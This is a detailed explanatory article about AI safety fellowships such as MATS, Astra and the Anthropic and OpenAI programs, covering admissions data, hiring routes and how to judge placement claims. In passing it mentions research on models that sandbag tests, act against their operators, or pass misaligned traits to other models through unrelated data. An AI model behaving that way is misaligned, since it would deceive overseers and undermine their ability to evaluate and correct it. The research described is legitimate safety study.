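# Training programs that lead into AI safety jobs: MATS, Anthropic Fellows, Astra and others

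## The programs and the jobs they lead to

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement in which someone new to the field works on a project under an experienced researcher, called a mentor. AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intended. The main fellowships last three to five months and usually produce something public, such as a paper or a dataset. Many fellows then take jobs at AI companies, government institutes or nonprofits.

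The best-known independent programs are MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, and Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, a nonprofit research center in Berkeley. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build AI models and hire safety researchers, also run their own programs.

### Why employers hire this way

When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced a fellowship in 2024, it said that the field needed a broader pool of researchers and that many capable engineers and scientists were interested but unsure how to move into it. Its staff had also tried the arrangement informally, finishing about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Leading venues had published many of them.

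Another, simpler motive is to evaluate potential hires, though this is not emphasized in the announcement. After working with someone for four months, a mentor knows much more about that person than an interview panel can learn in a day, and if the match is poor, the contract expires.

This probably matters more in AI safety than in ordinary software hiring because of the skills employers have wanted. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes how Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, sorts researchers into three types. "Connectors" define new research agendas and often found organizations, "Iterators" develop an existing agenda through experiments and analysis, and "Amplifiers" help research teams grow. Employers have historically wanted Iterators most. Skill at running experiments is hard to prove on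 paper, which may be part of why newcomers still struggle to get in even though many organizations are hiring.

### The three kinds of employer

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have their own safety teams. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page describes one such team's work. Some of its researchers develop methods and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Others test whether the models stay that way in a broad range of circumstances, and build safeguards around them. The team also shapes the persona Claude presents to users. Safety work at a lab is therefore closely tied to the product, which is one reason people dispute where it ends and capabilities work (making models more capable) begins.

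Government institutes are the smallest group by number of employers. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both evaluate advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists both among the employers of Astra's first cohort. Some former fellows have reached senior posts. For example, Joseph Bloom, who took part in the fifth MATS cohort, is now UK AISI's Head of Model Transparency. Bloom's team has studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

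The nonprofits are more varied. Redwood Research works on AI control, which means finding ways to use a model safely when it might be working against its operators. METR measures what models can do and gives outsiders an assessment of the risks. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, a former MATS fellow now works on how countries could verify an agreement to restrain AI development.

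The division into three leaves out some employers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the program's main web page, also lists university groups, start-ups such as Goodfire, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving among the places that have hired its alumni. Some fellows start their own organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London research organization Apollo Research, credits MATS with its existence. Hobbhahn says that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the program let future colleagues watch each other's research before committing to anything. A job advertisement could not offer that, though MATS did choose to print this testimonial.

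### Independent programs: MATS and Astra

MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes as a collaboration between the university's faculty and students. In late 2021 SERI ran a six-week trial with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It asked the tutors of an introductory reading course to recommend candidates. Participants worked ten paid hours a week, read through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger then decided who would go on to two months of original work. Kidd, a participant before becoming a director, recalled on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that the trial had five people.

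SERI originally wanted theorists who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments, and it called the program ML Alignment Theory Scholars. For the second round, in the summer of 2022, SERI listed six mentors and brought the participants to Berkeley. MATS has since become an independent charity with seven tracks: theory, machine-learning experiments, governance, forecasting and strategy, computer security, biological risk, and founding new organizations. Kidd compares the approach to an index fund, in that MATS supports a range of research because nobody knows which line will succeed.

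The main MATS program now lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, and fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Each mentor stream, the group of fellows under one mentor or a small team, has its own research area. A research manager helps each fellow plan the project and clear obstacles. Fellows have no standard background, and the alumni whom MATS features include an undergraduate, a physicist, people with doctorates in machine learning and one person with no academic background.

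By September 2026, MATS counted 631 researchers who had taken part since late 2021. In January, the host of the Cognitive Revolution had put the number of alumni at about 446. The two figures may cover slightly different groups, since participants in a running cohort are not yet alumni, but they suggest the program grew quickly during the year.

Astra is longer and more centered on one site. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes a five-month, in-person program at the Berkeley center, with the current cohort running from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows based in Britain can use a second site in London. Projects may cover technical work, governance, strategy or field-building. For the technical stream, Constellation asks for strong Python programming, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, and a habit of taking charge of vague problems, though some mentors want more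 than basic knowledge. At the start, host organizations pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one with their mentor.

Astra gives its fellows contact with others in the field, since Constellation, which runs the program, houses AI safety organizations and reports more than 300 visits a week from experts. For people further along, Constellation also runs a Visiting Fellowship of three to six months for those who already work full-time in AI safety, and an incubator for new organizations.

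Organizations outside the labs run the independent programs, but many of the mentors are lab employees. Hubinger worked at MIRI in MATS's early days and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety measures could fail. The MATS page features four of Hubinger's former fellows. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, another safety research organization. Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein joined Anthropic, where Treutlein works on alignment stress-testing, the focus of Hubinger's team. These four were picked for a promotional page, so they are weak evidence about the typical fellow. They show that an independent program can lead directly to a job at a mentor's employer or elsewhere.

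### Programs run by a prospective employer

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with applications due in January 2025 and a start that March. Anthropic planned it to last six months and intended it mainly for mid-career technical professionals, though anyone could apply. Anthropic hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

The program has since become shorter and much larger. Fellows now work for four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 of them since early 2025. The company doesn't require a doctorate, publications or previous machine learning experience, and has taken people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Research areas include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study the misbehavior.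 One group of fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that favored owls produced strings of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. Misaligned behavior also spread this way.

Anthropic controls this research mainly through the choice of question. Its mentors pitch projects within the company's priorities, and fellows choose one and help shape it. According to a job-board copy of Anthropic's notice for the cohorts from July 2026 onward, fellows get a shared workspace in Berkeley or London and mostly use openly available models and public interfaces. A company's fellowship may therefore not give fellows access to unreleased models.

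OpenAI followed on April 6, 2026, by announcing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, including social scientists and privacy specialists, and prioritized research ability over credentials. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, alongside that center's own fellows. They must produce a substantial piece of research by the end of the program, and they don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

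The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the program hours after the New Yorker published an investigation into the company's treatment of safety. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The article questioned whether outside fellows can replace research done in-house. This history is a concern for applicants because a fellowship can lead to a job only if there is a team to join. The closures don't show how many safety researchers OpenAI employs, so it would be sensible to ask a prospective mentor which team they are on and whether it is hiring.

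### Earlier steps and policy routes

Many fellows complete a smaller program first. Naci Cankaya, the MIRI researcher who works on verification, did a supervised project at SPAR before MATS. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory, describes ARENA as the training that makes the research programs accessible. LASR Labs is harder to classify as a smaller program because it lasts 13 weeks, about as long as MATS.

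Policy has its own programs. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a cohort from various professions and academic disciplines, some of whom took on subjects new to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants.

| Program | Route | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
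| SPAR | Research | A part-time, remote project with a mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | Research | A part-time, online project in a team |
| ARENA | Technical skills | A bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for engineers moving into alignment |
| LASR Labs | Research | 13 weeks in London, in small teams that take a project through to publication |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | Policy | A supervised research project on AI governance; about three months in the winter 2026 round |
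| Horizon | Policy | A placement in US policy work for people with technical expertise |
| Federation of American Scientists | Policy | Development of detailed proposals for governing advanced AI |

### The move toward senior recruits

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began to recruit people much more senior than usual. Its Residency, which took applications until November 22, is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers. They don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, preferably in San Francisco, and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic (2026) argues that as models improve, research depends more and more on setting an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other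 quantitative fields can often do this already.

Kidd described a similar trend in an interview about ten months earlier, saying that demand had begun to shift away from Iterators as organizations grew and AI coding agents made the engineering easier. Both accounts come from people who run such programs, and neither is based on published hiring data. Anthropic was also still open to newcomers, and was taking applications for a January cohort of ordinary fellows.

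Anthropic also recruits from outside technical fields. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* notice offers a four-month position starting in January 2027 to people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows evaluate, improve and apply Claude's abilities in their own fields, which includes building environments for training the model. Much of this looks like capabilities work, so funders and applicants who care about the distinction may want to read the duties before counting it as a safety fellowship.

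MATS made a similar move in August 2026 with a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. MATS (2026) divides it into three tracks. Anchor is a two-year staff position for someone with an independent agenda, and Incubation is for founders of new agendas or organizations. Bridge is mainly for established researchers from neighboring fields, such as professors of machine learning, who need time to build a record in AI safety. It is also open to MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

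## From application to job offer

MATS admissions are the easiest to follow step by step because more information about them is public than for any other program. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, roughly 1 in 18. The most detailed account of that round is MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026. It has no named author and looks machine-written (its notes include phrases like "Saved to project memory"), and its commentary contradicts its tables in several places. The counts are probably sound, but the interpretation needs checking.

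### Screening and scoring

Applicants had until January 18, 2026 to fill in a general form about their background and motivation and pick one or more research tracks, which MATS said took most people one to two hours. An AI model then removed the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell below the minimum. According to its *Summer 2026* page, MATS banned applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a task allowed it.

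For the next and largest cut, an AI model scored each person's materials against a set of rubrics. In the empirical track, which covers machine-learning experiments and attracted three-quarters of applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 for people whose experience was far from the streams they wanted. A physicist with full marks but no related research would therefore lose a fifth of the total score.

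MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the resulting numbers. By design, the round sent about 600 people on to mentors, counting only the empirical track.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the AI screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
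| Made at least one mentor's list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 1,059 applicants reached mentors, rather than 804, so that row is less certain than the others.

### Choice by a mentor

At this point applicants chose particular mentor streams. Mentors read the applications, held interviews, set work tests and ranked the people they wanted. Kidd said on *Into AI Safety* that the work test set by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes about ten hours. Roughly three-quarters of the applicants at this stage were not ranked by any mentor. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 who were ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list. By MATS's count, 40 of the 108 people who accepted got their first-choice stream and 66 got one of their top three.

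Mentors look for different things. In the 2026 data, mentors in interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skill, while those in AI control streams cared more about software engineering and soft skills. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 applicant who received interview invitations from twelve mentors and acceptances from five, which was unusually many. Even so, more than half of the mentors who offered an interview did not accept this person, so a rejection by one stream is weak evidence about an applicant.

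Having worked in the field seems to help. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of the rest. People who had applied before also did better, at 15.2% compared with 6.2% for newcomers, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Neither comparison shows that the referee or the second attempt made the difference. For example, people who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again. About a quarter of applicants were returning, and MATS says that a past rejection doesn't count against anyone.

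Applicants to most MATS streams know who their mentor would be before they accept. Anthropic fellows choose a project, and with it a mentor, only after the selection process. According to Anthropic's notice for security fellows starting in May and July 2026, Constellation handles the applications, and candidates go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

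One large group of MATS mentors, the "megastream", works in much the same way. Applicants submit one application for all of its mentors. When the program starts, Anthropic runs a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects. Fellows try out projects for about a week and submit their preferences, and whoever presented the assigned project becomes the main mentor. This suits a strong applicant with no fixed research interest, but fellows accept a place without knowing who will supervise them, and the supervisor matters a lot later.

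### Whether selection finds good researchers

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Comparing these ratings with the original applications is the most direct test available of how well MATS selects fellows, and the results aren't very encouraging.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines scores on a standard coding test from applicants to the three cohorts before summer 2026. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one would have the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. Among the fellows, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

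The application as a whole predicted ratings better. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the same three cohorts, based on samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The commentary gives the figure as under 25% in every cohort, but it was higher in two of the three. The cohort with the 8% figure was the only one without scores from central reviewers, so human judgment may have helped predict ratings in a way that test results and education did not.

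These figures may make selection look worse than it is, because only people who got in have ratings. If a coding test keeps out people who can't code, the remaining differences in coding skill among fellows may not matter much. On the other hand, a model with several predictors and about 60 people will explain some of the variation by chance. The ratings are also crude, since mentors tend to give a fellow similar marks on all four qualities. MATS may well be good at removing unsuitable people, but nobody can check this without following the people it rejects. Luck probably plays a large part in which borderline applicants get in.

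As of May, the summer 2026 scoring system had not been tested this way because mentors had not yet rated that cohort. Its scores did agree fairly well with mentors' choices of whom to rank. The analysis recommended that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still listed a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the empirical track, along with an assessment of research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

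Kidd takes a more favorable view of selection. In late 2025, a critic commenting on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of participants could not explain at the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had all risen consistently, and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The May analysis doesn't strongly support either side, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Higher coding scores are also poor evidence if they don't predict performance, and a lower acceptance rate may only mean that more people applied. Kidd and the critic partly disagreed about what makes a good fellow, because Kidd was measuring technical ability and the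 critic cared more about understanding the risk.

### The project and the extension

The fellow and mentor usually settle on a question in the first weeks. The fellow writes a research plan, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, and presents a poster at a closing symposium. Twelve weeks is very little time for publishable research, and MATS said in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. About 80% of those who apply get in, so people applying to the program can treat the extension as its normal second half.

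The extension is often the more productive half of the program. In a review of its four-month 2024 extension, MATS reported that 75% of fellows had published their results in some form. Many said the extension was the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge.

### What turns a project into a job

After MATS's winter 2023–24 program, mentors said that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish at a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI safety team. Alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey credited better skills and a stronger résumé somewhat more often than connections or a mentor's reference.

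Nina Panickssery had both a paper and a well-placed mentor. As a fellow under Hubinger in summer 2023, Panickssery worked on steering Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. The resulting paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology. Any employer could read the paper, but at Anthropic, where Panickssery went next, Hubinger could also vouch for its author. It is hard to tell from outside whether the paper or the mentor mattered more.

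When the mentor's employer runs the program, the link to hiring is explicit. Anthropic asks for fellows who are interested in working there full-time, and says strong performance is a sign that a fellow may be a good fit. It doesn't guarantee a job, but its notice for the mid-2026 security cohorts reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer.

Joseph Bloom, whose mentor was Nanda, joined the UK AI Security Institute without having a mentor who worked there. Bloom maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, two software packages for studying the inside of language models, and published a paper while mentoring at LASR Labs. Useful software can show an employer much the same thing as a paper, and future colleagues may already be using it.

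Founders also need references when they seek funding. Marius Hobbhahn had completed a doctorate in machine learning and done independent alignment research before starting Apollo Research, and he published several pieces on interpretability around the time of the fellowship. Kidd said on *Into AI Safety* that senior researchers often also advise on strategy, so their recommendations help a new nonprofit raise money. Funders may then provide three to six months of seed funding for a first version. All three are among the alumni whom MATS chose to feature, not typical fellows.

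### What employers said they lacked

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They said the main shortage was of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can take on only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organizations with money to hire still turn people away and prefer those who need little supervision. When judging candidates, the interviewees put the most weight on having worked with the person or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, in their view, professors praise all their students highly.

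Judging by the interviews, fellows also have a better chance at research posts in labs than at posts putting safety methods into products. The product posts require years of engineering experience, and labs mostly fill them with engineers they already employ. In the table below, the suggestions for programs come from the interviews, and the advice to fellows follows from them.

| What employers lacked | What a fellow can do | What a program can do |
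|---|---|---|
| References they can compare | Ask the mentor to describe specific work, speed and independence | Have every mentor complete the same structured evaluation |
| Proof that someone can work alone | Choose and defend the next experiment before asking the mentor | Observe fellows for longer than three months |
| Experience with large codebases | Contribute to an established open-source project | Give fellows a shared codebase and computing cluster |
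| Knowledge of how government works | Look for an internship in a government office | Place fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks |

Employers disagreed on how long a trial should last. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. A program can't fully serve both screening and research, and a short trial is riskier for an applicant who wants a publication.

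These are impressions from organizations that MATS selected, and MATS benefits if employers value fellowships. There is also some reason to doubt that references deserve so much weight. In the one cohort with suitable data, knowing whether a fellow had a referee at an AI safety organization barely improved predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was included. But that comparison used only where the referee worked, and a detailed letter could be more informative.

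### Where the route fails

Most fellows in the 2024 extension hoped to join a frontier lab. When MATS followed up about five months later, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. One person had joined a lab, but not to work on safety. Three of the 18 respondents had no job. MATS blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program into industry, and gaps in skills or research experience. The sample is small and predates Anthropic's fellowship, so it's a poor guide to the chances of joining a lab in 2026, but the same problems could affect a fellow who has only one employer in mind.

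Good work doesn't create a vacancy, either. Some larger employers in the 2025 interviews had people free to supervise newcomers but no permission to hire. If the mentor's team isn't hiring, the fellow needs a paper or reference that persuades someone else to hire them. Some people take another fellowship instead, and a few in the 2024 extension saw repeating MATS as their best realistic option. A second placement makes sense if it gives the fellow more independence or a different mentor. Otherwise, it may only postpone the problem of finding a job.

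Visas are another obstacle. About half of MATS fellows are international, and MATS can arrange J-1 visas for the United States. Anthropic could not sponsor visas for its mid-2026 security fellows, who had to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. It does sponsor visas for many permanent employees, so someone ineligible for the fellowship may still be able to apply directly for a job.

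## How to read the published outcomes

Most fellowships advertise a placement rate, the share of former fellows in a given kind of job at a given date. These rates are often 70% or more, but they are a poor basis for ranking the programs because each program chose its own definition and most don't explain how they counted.

### The current claims

| Publisher and date | Claim | Share of whom | What counts |
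|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, September 2026 | 75% | Alumni, number not given (631 people have taken part) | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025, number not given | Working on AI safety or security |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts, number not given | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
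| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Over 65% | Fellows (more than 200 since early 2025) | Published work from the fellowship |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Over 40% | Fellows from previous cohorts, number not given | Received a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Over 80% | Fellows from previous cohorts, number not given | Produced a paper |
| Constellation, May 2026 | Over 80% | Astra's first cohort, size not given | Working full-time in AI safety |

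Anthropic changed what it counted during 2026, which may explain some of the apparent drop in its results. The January notice counted people who received an offer, while the autumn figure counts people who joined, and some people turn offers down. The early cohorts were also small. Anthropic planned its first for 10 to 15 people, and in a group of 12, one person changes the rate by about eight percentage points. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, attributes the figure of over 80% for papers to that first cohort and reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts got an offer from the company. That range suggests the offer rate varied a good deal between cohorts.

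Publication rates depend on how long ago people finished. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 10 of the 12 respondents from the sixth program's extension had published something, but only 6 of the 18 from the eighth program's extension, the most recent, had. A fast-growing program always has many recent fellows, so its overall rate can fall even if each cohort does as well as the last. This may explain some of Anthropic's drop from 80% to 65%, and why MATS's placement rate is lower in 2026 than in 2025, when MATS left out recent graduates.

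"Published" is also a broad term. In an earlier survey, 68% of MATS alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on LessWrong, an online forum. An applicant who wants a conference paper can ask how many fellows published one.

### Who answers a survey

The earlier MATS survey, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it is better documented than the newer claims. It covered alumni of the first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in the field. The other 29% were doing research independently.

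A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, and 78% of the 72 who replied is 56 people. If none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36% (56 of 157). If all of them did, it was 90% (141 of 157). Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was probably somewhat below 78%, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

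Published outcomes also depend heavily on whether they count independent researchers, who may have a well-funded project or be between jobs. In MATS's follow-up to the 2024 extension, 18 of the 36 fellows responded. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 33% were doing independent research and only 6% were at technical safety organizations.

With so few people, small decisions about whom to include can change a result. MATS first reported that 7% of its 2024 respondents worked on AI capabilities. It then removed two people who had finished the program too late to qualify and two who had replied too late, which left one person, or 1.4%, working on capabilities.

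The 2025 survey is larger but harder to use. MATS received 123 replies and analyzed 106 of them. It said at about that time that it had supported more than 450 researchers, so perhaps a quarter replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organizations, but its commentary gives 50% to 80% or more.

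Looking people up avoids non-response. Christopher Clay did this for 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Clay estimated that about 80% had stayed in AI safety and that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on safety teams. Clay used AI tools to collect some of the data, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and described the results as directional. The results still give some reason to think the true rate for MATS is nearer the top of the 36% to 90% range than the bottom.

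Clay's count of repeated fellowships needed less judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows went on to another, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows. Two programs can each count the same person as a success, so a funder who adds up the programs' claims can count that person twice. It is also unclear from the claims in the table whether a second fellowship counts as working in the field. If it does, some of the people counted as placed are still looking for a job.

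### What no program has published

Even a complete and accurate list of where alumni work would not show a program's counterfactual impact, meaning what changed because of the program. Measuring that requires a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters looked for such comparisons at 17 programs, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published one.

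Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, with no stake in the programs. The audit also found that basic information was missing. Only two programs gave a response rate for their surveys, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Some of the highest rates appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs reported that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts, and Talos, a policy fellowship, gave its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, said that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates.

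Thomas-Walters also thought the best-funded programs shared the least. Ryan Kidd of MATS disagreed. He believes AI Safety Camp, the only program to commission and publish an outside assessment, did so because it was struggling to raise money. He also pointed out that MATS has the most money and shares a lot of data. The audit ranks MATS among the most transparent programs, so there is at least one large exception to the pattern.

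Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Other readers replied that choosing which grants to make is a different task from measuring what a program caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but said people with the necessary knowledge of AI safety are hard to hire. The unpublished work may well be good, but applicants and other funders can't check it, so the only evidence they have from it is that Coefficient Giving keeps funding MATS.

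Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, has published some results of a 2023 survey of a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four main influences on their careers without choosing from a list, and 60% mentioned a program or organization that the grantmaker's own team funded. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization (20%). This is decent evidence that such programs influence people, but most respondents had already entered the field, so the survey can't show how many would have done so anyway.

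The audit led to one improvement. ML4Good, a training organization outside the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It also said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Whether the fellow would have got there anyway

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds someone to the field only if the fellow would not have got such a job without the program and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise, the program has only changed who works where.

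In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. This is better evidence about whether MATS needs to pay so much than about whether the program is needed. Thomas-Walters cites it as evidence that many fellows would have entered alignment research anyway, since people that motivated would probably have found a way in. This is plausible, but fellows need more than motivation. In the same survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Someone who would have come unpaid may still have been unable to find a mentor elsewhere.

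MATS's own counterfactual figure is also weak. In 2024, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS combined those two answers, which mean very different things. Participants are also poor judges of how their careers would have gone without the program.

Kidd's main reply is that MATS aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim for every placement to depend on the program. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, many of whom might have succeeded eventually. Kidd cited the same 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Six months is valuable if safety research has only a few years left to make a difference. Speed can also be measured, though, and Thomas-Walters suggested comparing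 how long fellows and similar rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes making such comparisons with a regression discontinuity design, a standard method for studying grants and competitive programs. A program with many good applicants must set a cutoff, and the people just above and just below it are much alike. If the two groups' careers later differ, the program is the likely cause.

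A program can take the application scores from a past round, find the people just above and just below the cutoff, and check how many were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and how many had published. Much of this information is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the program doesn't need to survey anyone. It does need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores. One reader of the audit recommended that programs publish their definitions and planned analysis in advance, because otherwise they could run the study privately and release it only if they liked the results.

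Some evidence suggests that small differences between applicants mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers over time. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically rose or fell by 1.4 points out of 10. One of the two who later did best started with a below-average rating.

The main difficulty is having enough people to compare. Suppose 70% of applicants just above the cutoff were in safety jobs after 18 months, compared with 55% of those just below. The program would advertise the 70%, but the evidence of its effect would be the 15-point gap. With *n* people on each side, the 95% margin of error for that gap is about 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/*n* + 0.55 × 0.45/*n*).

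| People on each side | Gap | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 points | ±19 | −4 to 34 points |
| 400 | 15 points | ±7 | 8 to 22 points |

With 50 people on each side of the cutoff, the data would be consistent with either a large benefit or none. A full regression discontinuity analysis needs even more people, because it must also estimate how outcomes rise with application scores. Few fellowships take more than 100 people at a time, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programs. The pooled result would show whether fellowships help in general, but would be weak evidence about any one of them.

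MATS has no single cutoff because mentors make the final choice, so the nearest equivalent would be to compare the last people to receive offers in each stream with the first people on that stream's waiting list. Someone who narrowly misses MATS may join Astra or another program instead. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best fellowship, which is useful to an applicant with two offers but understates the overall effect of fellowships.

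Another reader proposed a stronger test, a lottery among the best applicants in one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS forced others on them. Kidd also thought that even slightly weaker fellows could waste the most valuable mentors' time, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past rounds, which wouldn't affect mentors. People MATS rejected in 2024 or earlier already have at least 18 months of career history to examine.

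A more serious objection to the cutoff method is that it measures the program's effect on the wrong people. A reader who rates applicants for ML4Good wrote that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that they are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of finding a job, but less clearly true of founding an organization, where meeting the right people matters a lot. The method suits a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but, as Thomas-Walters accepts, it is less suited to deciding whether the program should exist.

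### Whether the employer would have found someone as good

None of the 17 programs had published anything on whether employers could have filled the same jobs equally well without them. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an organization to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Other programs could collect similar evidence by asking hiring managers, whenever they hire a fellow, who else was on the final list and what they would have done without that person.

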